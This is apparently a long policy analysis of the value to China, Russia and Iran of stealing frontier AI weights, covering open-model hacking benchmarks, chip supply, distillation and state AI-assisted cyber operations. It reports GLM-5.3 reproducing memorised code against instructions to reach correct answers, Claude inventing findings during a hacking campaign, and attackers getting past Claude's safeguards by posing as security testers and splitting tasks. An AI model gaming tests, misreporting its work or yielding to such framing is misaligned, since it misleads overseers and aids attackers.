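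Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported Anthropic's own tests of the model and concluded that open models could now build complete attacks. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

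Chance could easily produce a difference of six successes in 410 attempts. The total suggests ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws, and attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, so the result is less precise than 410 separate trials would be. Still, it makes it unlikely that open models were far behind Mythos Preview at this task.

Anthropic's other tests gave similar results. On an internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in four of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. Working with human researchers, it also found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Epoch has since used GLM-5.3 to turn newly published Firefox fixes into working attacks, so the evidence for this ability doesn't come only from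 Anthropic.

Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in alarm about open ones. But it had limited Mythos Preview to selected users, and a finding that a free model nearly equals it makes that restriction look less useful, so self-interest doesn't obviously explain the result. CAISI, which has no product to sell, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It put the lag at about four months, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

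Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, an older model than Mythos 5. The Reuters report calls Mythos Preview "Mythos", which makes the two easy to confuse, and the security commentary discussed earlier claimed that GLM-5.3 was already as capable as Mythos 5. SC Media noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had also overtaken Mythos Preview on ExploitBench before GLM-5.3 came out. GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best closed model of April, but closed models had improved by August.

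Irregular, an AI security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three (23%) at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. In a separate assessment, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten (90%). The comparison is rough because the two sets of attacks were not identical, but the differences between them would have to be very large to account for the whole gap. The 23% is also a generous figure, since it includes any attack that GLM-5.3 completed even once.

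Epoch estimates a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than CAISI does. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on 16 October 2026, puts the model level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of cyber capability. The two estimates may differ less than they seem to, depending on the date Epoch counted back from. Epoch's general index counts back from each day. If the cyber study counted back from its publication date, its estimate points to between mid-March and mid-April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. CAISI's four months, counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, also points to April, so both estimates would put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of that spring. If Epoch counted back from August, the estimates do differ by two or three months, and Epoch's points to models from January or February, such as Opus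 4.6.

### Why the real gap may be wider or narrower

Most of these estimates use public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can train a model on. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. If so, the real lag is longer than four months.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 offers direct evidence on this because it used both public benchmarks and CAISI's own private one, PortBench. PortBench requires a model to rewrite a working program in a different programming language. The table gives some of the scores in per cent.

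| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private): rewriting programs | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public): repairing software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (public): olympiad-level science | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (public): graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (public): school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

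GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by six points on the public test of software repair and by 36 points on the private test. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Practice on public questions may not explain the whole difference, because PortBench is also harder, and a harder test leaves more room for models to differ. The mathematics test is now too easy to separate the models, which all get nearly everything right. Whichever explanation is right, a thief who looked only at the public scores would underestimate what GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview adds for large programming jobs.

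In tests separate from its simulated attacks, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the researchers had told it not to, and so reached correct answers by breaking the rules. A test that checks only whether the answer is right would count these as successes. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports the two sets of results separately. The cheating doesn't discredit the three completed attacks, but it does make GLM-5.3's scores on ordinary coding benchmarks harder to trust. Memory can also help an attacker exploit a well-known flaw, though it is much less useful against one that nobody has written about.

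The simulated networks are also easier for every model to attack than a real company's would be. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, no penalty for setting off an alarm, and a route through the network that its designers deliberately included. This probably helps weaker models most, because they make more mistakes, and mistakes have fewer consequences in the simulation.

Other evidence suggests that the gap is narrower than measured. AISI did not tune the open models to its tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI used a prompt wording that Z.ai recommends for mathematics questions, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Dennison said the biggest differences in Semgrep's tests came from the software around the model, which picks out the relevant code and directs the model to the places worth attacking. Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex work for longer by raising its budget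 from two million tokens to ten million, and the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

Closed models also benefit from better software and bigger budgets, so these improvements don't automatically close the gap. But an attacker has to compare a stolen model with the best version of an open model after some months of adaptation, and published tests mostly measure open models as first released. Open models are also cheap enough to run that an attacker can afford many more attempts.

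Compression and refusals seem to have had little effect on the open models' results. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, but Z.ai appears to serve the same version to customers, and CAISI first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten attack-building tasks CAISI used to test its safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's narrow tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again.

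AISI describes the effect of not tuning as slight, but the private software test showed a 36-point difference, compared with six on the public one. The true gap in programming is therefore probably wider than the headline figures. The evidence on hacking is more mixed. ExploitBench is public, so a model could have been trained on its questions, but that can't explain the attacks GLM-5.3 built from previously unknown flaws.

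### Restricted and unreleased models

All of these lags compare open models with closed models that outsiders could test. Some of the models a thief would most want are not available to ordinary customers.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but, worried that criminals would use it, gave it only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The US government briefly limited access to the latest versions through an export control directive, but has since lifted the directive. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. ExploitBench results suggest that GLM-5.3 took about four months to match Mythos Preview at building browser attacks.

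A restriction can therefore remain in place after it has stopped keeping an ability out of attackers' hands. A criminal who stole Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 could have used it for several months while no open model came close. Stealing it that autumn would have added very little for writing attacks on browsers, though it might still have helped with other tasks. The restriction did give software companies time to repair flaws, and attackers can't use a later open model or a stolen copy to exploit those flaws against anyone who has installed the repairs.

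GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a closed model that is still ahead of open ones. OpenAI limits its full hacking abilities to selected users, and nothing in Irregular's results suggests that an open model was near it by the end of October 2026. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September. If open models trailed it by four to seven months, as measured for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, they would match it between January and April 2027. A thief who obtained Astra in early December 2026 would then have an advantage for about one to four months.

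That forecast could easily be wrong. AISI said in July that its lag did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 then repeated at least part of one of those jumps within weeks, which supports using the lag as a forecast, but it is a single case. An open model might also match Astra on some tasks long before it could complete nine attacks out of ten.

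Unreleased models are harder to place because few outside measurements of them exist. Epoch leaves a model out of its general index if the model has too few public benchmark results. Its data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no index score. Epoch also says its four-month estimate of the gap may be too short because leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or business reasons.

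Anthropic's Model 2, described in the first section, had a lead of about a month in general capability. Adding that to Epoch's estimates would put open models five to seven months behind the best model inside the company. But Model 2's lead was much larger on the test of whether it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, and there is no published estimate of how far open models trail in that ability.

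Cryptography, the science of keeping messages secret, could matter even more to a spy agency. AI companies have disclosed findings in this field, and Anthropic did so in published papers. The National Security Agency, which breaks codes and secures communications for the US government, has issued a warning. According to a joint US statement of 2 December 2026, there is no immediate and widespread threat.

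That wording is reassuring for banks and for most people who send encrypted messages. It is less conclusive about theft, because an intelligence service doesn't need a widespread weakness. A single flaw in one system that a rival relies on could be very valuable, provided the rival doesn't know about it. Publishing a finding makes it less valuable, because defenders can read the paper too. But the model that can produce the next finding keeps its value, and a government that stole it would have no reason to publish what it found.

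## China, which has strong laboratories of its own

Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so China's best alternative to a stolen American model is one that its own laboratories built. Those laboratories may have slightly better models than published test results show, because companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai can use their new models before releasing them. China also has hacking groups and intelligence services able to mount operations in RAND's two highest grades. It probably has a better chance than any other possible thief of stealing a frontier model, but it has little reason to try for everyday uses of AI.

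China trails the United States much more in computing power than in model quality. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from a careers charity, the best Chinese models scored about as well in 2026 as American ones had six and a half months earlier, but the United States had roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. Stolen weights might narrow the gap in model quality, but they would not give China more chips.

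### The shortage of chips

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power in the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Their share had fallen over time, and each of the largest American cloud companies owned more than all the Chinese companies combined.

That count leaves some chips out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because indictments and press investigations account for only about 300,000, and Epoch had to estimate the rest. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes these and estimates a total equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, with a range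 of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch puts the world total at 20 million, so China may have the use of about a seventh. The ratio of 16 to one probably describes the chips Chinese companies openly own better than the chips they can use.

Chinese factories can't fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that an AI chip needs beside its processor. The 4% estimate includes chips made with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, David Feith cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Huawei would produce 1 to 2% as much AI computing power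 as the United States.

Market share can make China's chipmakers look stronger than they are, because it counts cards rather than computing power. Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI cards sold in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. But Feith says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

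On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule to limit the renting of advanced chips abroad. Exporters now need a licence to send these chips to any data centre that will give companies from China, Russia, Iran and other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s or H200s. Data centres that already serve companies from restricted countries have 90 days to get a licence. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) says the rule took effect immediately, but Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* gives the effective date as 19 November.

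The rule could hurt China, because rented chips abroad might supply a quarter of its AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to an Institute for Progress estimate cited by Singh. It is too early to say how well the rule works, and earlier controls let many chips through. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China.

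Some of the shortage is Beijing's own choice. In May 2026 the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten large Chinese companies, but the deals stalled because Chinese regulators had not cleared them, according to Forkast, a business news site. Beijing would presumably have cleared them if computing power were its overriding priority, so it seems willing to accept some scarcity to help its own chipmakers.

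### What weights are worth without more chips

Moonshot came close to the limit of its servers and stopped taking new subscribers while it added capacity, according to *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, a primer from the technology analysis firm Creative Strategies. A stolen American model would not have helped, because it would have attracted more users to the same machines. China's own models are already good enough to sell to the public or use throughout its factories, but a shortage of chips holds it back.

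But the chip shortage also makes stealing weights more attractive, because a country that steals a trained model doesn't need the chips to train it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the computing power companies use to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. A country that can't keep up with that growth gains more from stealing the weights than a country that can.

Running a stolen model for a few users takes little hardware. Lambda serves one copy of Kimi K3 on 16 chips, so 750 chips, the threshold for the new American rule, would run more than 40 copies. The best closed models may be bigger than Kimi K3, but 750 chips leaves a large margin. A hacking unit or a small research group could therefore use a stolen model without a new data centre. The chip shortage is a good reason to doubt that theft would help China commercially, but a spy agency could still benefit.

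### Learning from American answers

Chinese developers already get some of the capabilities of American models through distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A developer can buy the answer to a hard question once and train on it many times, which suits a country short of chips.

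In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American agency that protects civilian networks, accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a commentary that favours tighter controls, repeats the claim without giving evidence. Even if Kratsios is right, Kimi K3 still trails Fable 5, so distillation gave Moonshot less than a copy of Fable 5 would have.

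People disagree about how much of China's progress came from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither the official nor the two people explained how they reached their conclusions.

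The disagreement matters for theft because American companies are trying to stop distillation. If distillation explains most of China's progress, stopping it would leave Chinese laboratories further behind and make stolen weights more valuable, but it would change little if Chinese engineering explains most of that progress. Blocking distillation completely looks difficult. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that direct attempts may be simple enough for companies to stop, but that buying conversations with the models from third parties is much harder to prevent.

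A stolen model would be more useful for distillation than a rented one. Its owners could ask it as many questions as their chips allowed and see the probability it assigned to each possible next word, which carries more information than the finished answer. They could then train a smaller Chinese model that kept much of the stolen model's skill at a given task and cost less to run. Even if the stolen weights soon went out of date, some of their value would last, because what the Chinese model had learned would carry over into later versions. But the same Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs, and that risk would also apply to distilling a stolen model.

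### What a lead of a few months is worth

David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI, estimated that America led China by six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". If he is right, a theft that erased the lead would matter a great deal, even though it would not put China ahead and China would have reached the same point by itself within a year.

The argument is strongest for restricted models with military or intelligence uses. For example, the operator of a Chinese power grid or telephone network that had no access to Mythos Preview had to look for flaws in its own systems with weaker tools, and had to worry that an American agency might have the stronger one. A state in that position has both defensive and offensive reasons to want the model until its own laboratories catch up.

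Whether Beijing thinks about AI in Sacks's terms is less clear. Kyle Chan told the US House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party in written testimony that Chinese policymakers and industry are mostly running other races: to make models more efficient, to get people to adopt them, and to build them into physical machines. Having the best model in the world for five months would do little for any of these. Analysts at Creative Strategies disagree, and think China sees AI as an arms race between countries in which financial returns come second. Each view could be true of different parts of the Chinese government. The industry ministry may not want an American model that it couldn't use openly, while the intelligence services may want it very much.

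### A stolen model as a research assistant

Banerjee's example of an unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast is the main reason to think China could gain more than a few months. A relevant figure comes from a September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development, which reported that as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and a high figure is good publicity for the company, so the trend is probably more reliable than the level.

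If AI does a share *s* of the research instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research goes 1 / (1 − *s*) times as fast. That is 1.35 times as fast at 26% and twice as fast at 50%. If Chinese models are about six months behind, a Chinese laboratory using them would be roughly where Anthropic was in February, with almost no gain in speed. The table compares that laboratory with one that has stolen the newer model and keeps the advantage for six months. Only the first row uses reported figures.

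| AI's share of research with the stolen model | Share with the laboratory's own model | Speed with each | Extra progress over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1% | 1.35 and 1.01 | 2 months |
| 50% | 26% | 2.0 and 1.35 | 4 months |
| 75% | 50% | 4.0 and 2.0 | 12 months |

On the reported figures, the theft gains about two months of research, and less if the advantage shrinks steadily over the six months. People worry because of the later rows, where each further step in automation adds more than the one before. A model that did three-quarters of a laboratory's research would therefore be worth far more to a rival than one that did a quarter, even if the lag in months stayed the same.

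There is little sign yet of the later rows. No public measurement has found a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. On Epoch's capability index, the best score rose from 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) to 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026), or about 16 points a year, close to the trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. This evidence isn't conclusive, because work that Claude led in August would mostly show up in models released later.

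The simple formula omits factors that could raise or lower the estimate. Claude also helps with research that it doesn't lead, so Anthropic's figure of 26% may understate its contribution. But that figure reflects Claude working with Anthropic's own code, tools and data, which a thief who took only the weights would not have. Experiments and the stolen model would both need chips, so a laboratory short of chips would gain less from extra ideas. Such a laboratory might gain more from a model that was unusually good at choosing which experiments to run.

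### Weights or know-how

A state that wants to speed up its own AI research might prefer to steal the methods rather than the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide these methods into those used before and during training, such as designing the model and choosing its data; those used to improve the model after training; and those used to make the finished model run faster or better. A thief could learn some of this from the weights, mainly the model's design, and could also study how the model works internally.

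Weights don't reveal how the company chose and cleaned its data, in what order it trained the model on different tasks, or which ideas it tried and abandoned. Those abandoned ideas can be the most expensive part. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and test runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. A thief who got only DeepSeek's weights would have the result of the final run but very little of what DeepSeek learned from the rest of its spending.

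A method also lasts longer, because a laboratory can use it in every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind people prefer. Someone who stole that method before its inventors published it could have improved every model they trained from then on, though the method alone would not have given them a model to use.

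According to the paper, a stolen method is worth little to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to use it. China has the engineers and the data but is short of chips. Better methods can partly make up for that shortage, since they improve efficiency about threefold a year. If an American laboratory's methods were a year ahead, stealing all of them would be worth about as much as tripling China's training chips. If they were six months ahead, it would be worth about as much as having 1.7 times as many chips. Even the larger gain would fall far short of making up for a sixteenfold shortage. DeepSeek's early models competed with leading American ones after using about a tenth of the computing power, which suggests that Chinese laboratories make good use of methods, including their own.

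Know-how is also easier to take. At a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues in May 2025, 20 experts in AI and security rated spying through people and exploiting staff carelessness as highly feasible for all attackers, from amateurs to the strongest states. Participants said that some of the most important ideas in AI are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Limits on how fast data can leave a company's servers don't stop an engineer from passing on such an idea from memory.

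Some know-how is much harder to steal, however. A complete training system can contain tens of thousands of lines of code that work only with the company's other software. Ideas also lose their value as other laboratories discover them independently, some within weeks. And a Chinese laboratory that heard about a promising method would have to use scarce chips to find out whether it worked, whereas a stolen model's abilities would already have been tested.

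A state with strong laboratories should usually prefer to steal the methods, while a hacking unit that needs a tool this month should prefer the weights. A well-placed spy could steal both. But if an attempt to steal the weights exposed the spy, China might lose a source of methods that had been useful for years. That loss would matter little to a state without laboratories.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

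In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations around the world. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), but did not publish its evidence. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

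Humans picked the targets and approved the important steps, such as going from exploring a network to attacking it. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours exploring a target, finding a flaw, and writing and using an attack, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. The hackers told Claude they worked for security companies testing their clients' defences, and they split the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate. They mostly used ordinary open-source hacking tools.

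If the attribution is right, a Chinese state group used an American model that its developer could monitor when it could have run a Chinese one in private. It presumably thought Claude was enough better, or Claude Code enough more convenient, to be worth the exposure. Anthropic watched the operation for ten days, banned the accounts, warned the victims and passed what it had learned to the authorities. If the hackers had had Claude's weights, they could have run the model without Anthropic seeing what they did.

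This is decent evidence that state hackers want better models than they can get at home, but weak evidence that they would steal the weights. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so it can't tell whether the same group was also using DeepSeek or Qwen, or whether other Chinese groups had given up on American models. Claude frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check all its results.

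Open models have improved a great deal since then, and a group that wanted privacy in late 2026 could download GLM-5.3. The campaign is therefore better evidence of the incentives in 2025 than of those today.

Some Chinese hackers do seem to have kept using Claude. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, mentions a later Anthropic report about a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The students were not necessarily working for the state, and they may have used Claude because they liked it.

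### Chen Yixin's article

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, who as minister of state security oversees Chinese intelligence, published an article on AI risks in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the country's internet regulator. One of the six risks he listed was a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, and he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of it. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) translates him as writing that the two models mark a point at which AI makes finding flaws and developing malicious software much more efficient, and that this seriously endangers China's critical infrastructure.

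He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China or mention China's own hacking. He also criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and presented AI as something all countries should share, Martin notes. He was partly arguing for tighter control of AI inside China and partly appealing to countries that resent American restrictions, so he had other reasons to make the American models sound formidable.

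Still, Chen heads the service most likely to order a theft, and he knows two restricted models by name and considers them dangerous in American hands. This makes it harder to argue that Beijing hasn't noticed the gap, but it isn't evidence that he wants to steal the models. American officials publicly worry about Kimi K3 too, and they have no need to steal it. By the time Chen wrote, GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview at building attacks on browsers, so the gap he described was already narrowing.

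### China's answers to the accusations

Beijing routinely denies conducting hacking operations, although researchers in Western governments and companies have often attributed such operations to China. American officials complained to Chinese regulators about distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026. According to a US official familiar with the exchange, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no specific commitments.

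The Chinese have a reasonable case here. Distillation is not illegal, and developers in many countries use it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service, but violating those terms is different from hacking into a company's computers. The American complaint is more persuasive about covert collection on an industrial scale, which Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, singled out when he threatened sanctions in July. Chinese developers seem unsure where the line falls. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that developers had asked their regulator what separates ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of their answers.

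American officials have accused Chinese companies of distilling models, smuggling chips and renting them abroad, all of which are ways of getting ahead without taking weights. None of these accusations involves China stealing a frontier model's weights. Most attacks by states never become public, so the lack of such an accusation is only weak evidence that no theft has happened.

### What discovery would cost

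The most obvious punishment for a theft would be to restrict China's access to chips, which are what it is shortest of. Bessent has said that sanctions and places on the Entity List, the American trade blacklist, are "on the table" over distillation, a milder offence than theft. Congress is considering several bills that would tighten controls on chips, and the House has already passed one that would stop China renting them. Proof that China had stolen the weights of a leading American model would make such bills much easier to pass.

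Beijing has been trying to prevent further export controls. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, who says China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". President Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested in an interview that week that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, and that the tariff truce runs until 10 January 2027. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. If China were caught stealing a frontier model, it would have put all of this at risk for a few months' advantage.

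Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a businesswoman whom American officials reportedly believe to be a Chinese spy. The new rule on rented chips followed within days. The officials' belief is unproven, and Washington already had reasons to close the loophole, so the scandal may only have affected the timing. But if the officials are right, Chinese intelligence was using her partly to get Nvidia's best chips sold to China, as one would expect if Beijing thinks chips matter more than weights.

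The threat of punishment deters China less if it expects to be punished anyway. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, told NDTV that the summit would not change America's basic choice to compete with China. A Chinese official who agreed with him might think that new controls were coming whatever China did, so China might as well steal the model. China can also retaliate by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs. The national security experts RAND interviewed thought that most intelligence services expect to remain undiscovered, and a service that expects this will give less weight to any threatened punishment.

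A summit could not undo the tighter security that would follow a known theft. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly no better defended than SL3, so a service like China's may already have a way in. Once they knew of a theft, the companies would look for it and might accept restrictions on their research that they have so far resisted. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. This is a personal estimate, and the only support for it in the NDTV report is his complaint that the companies do little vetting of staff. If he is right, those spies are probably worth more to China in place, passing on methods, than they would be after one large copy of the weights exposed them. China would then do best to wait for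 a model worth losing them for, such as one that did most of a laboratory's research.

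## States without leading laboratories

A country whose own AI models are far behind doesn't necessarily have more to gain from theft than China does, because it can download open-weight models. Suppose its best model is 25 points behind the best closed one on Epoch AI's index (an invented figure). The best open-weight model trails the best closed one by only about eight points, so downloading it would gain the country about 17. Stealing the closed model would add the other eight, as it would for anyone else with an internet connection.

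Russia, Iran and North Korea gain slightly more from theft than China does, because Chinese laboratories can use their own models before publishing them. But the three countries gain much less than the weakness of their own laboratories suggests. The bigger difference is that China can close the remaining gap with frontier models itself, while the other three have to wait for someone else to publish a better model.

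They are also short of chips. The United States bars exports of the most advanced chips to all three, and its November rule on rented computing power covers Russian and Iranian companies as well as Chinese ones. Estimates of China's computing power vary by a factor of more than two, and there is much less public evidence about the computing power of these three states.

### Russia

The best-documented case of state hackers building an open model into an attack is probably Russian. On 17 July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported that attackers had emailed government offices in the name of a ministry official (*UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software*, 2025). The attachment looked like a PDF but contained a program that CERT-UA calls LAMEHUG.

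According to SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a statement from the agency that CERT-UA belongs to, LAMEHUG lists an infected computer's hardware, running processes and network connections, searches three common folders for documents, and sends what it finds to the attackers. The program contains plain-language descriptions of these tasks, which a language model turns into commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* identifies the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. LAMEHUG reached it through an online service run by Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models.

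MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, describes LAMEHUG as the first known malware to query language models as part of its attack. MITRE attributes it to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, makes the same link with only moderate confidence.

A stolen frontier model would not have helped with this job, because a small model can easily turn "list the network connections" into a command. Qwen2.5-Coder has 32 billion parameters and would fit on one H200 chip. The hackers didn't need a chip of their own, because Hugging Face's machines ran the model. The design relied on an American company that could block the requests, but the hackers could have avoided this weakness by running Qwen on their own server.

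Russian-linked hackers have also used AI to disguise malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes two programs aimed at Ukrainian organisations, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that hackers padded with harmless code written by a language model. LONGSTREAM's code checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places, apparently to look like an ordinary administrative tool. Google doesn't name the model, but any recent open model could write this kind of filler.

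These cases show that open models are good enough for simple jobs. The cases are weak evidence about hard jobs, such as finding unknown flaws, because hackers who use a model for research on their own machines leave much less for investigators to find.

Russia could probably steal a frontier model. Grading a whole country on RAND's scale is a judgement, but Russia's intelligence services look capable of OC4 operations routinely and OC5 operations when the target matters enough. In 2020, hackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software and spent months undetected inside American government networks. If OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, as the Financial Times reported, neither could count on stopping a similar operation.

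Russia also has less to lose than China if it is caught stealing a model. It is already under heavy sanctions and has no promise of better chips to protect. The same is true of Iran and North Korea, so the "cost of getting caught" in the earlier formula is probably lower for all three than for China.

### Iran

In Google's reports, Iranian hackers have mostly appeared as users of Gemini, the company's own closed model. In February 2026 Google reported that APT42, an Iranian government-backed group, had used AI models to look up official email addresses and research its targets' business partners to make its approaches seem credible (Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*). The group also worked on a tool for collecting data from Google Maps, a system for managing SIM cards, and attacks on a known flaw in the file-compression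 program WinRAR, according to TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage*.

By September, APT42 was also using models to develop infrastructure for attacks and had tried to reverse-engineer software licensing to get round organisations' defences, according to ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli news report on Google's findings. Iranian propagandists were asking language models to write detailed instructions for image generators, down to the studio lighting and skin texture, to produce realistic pictures of people who don't exist.

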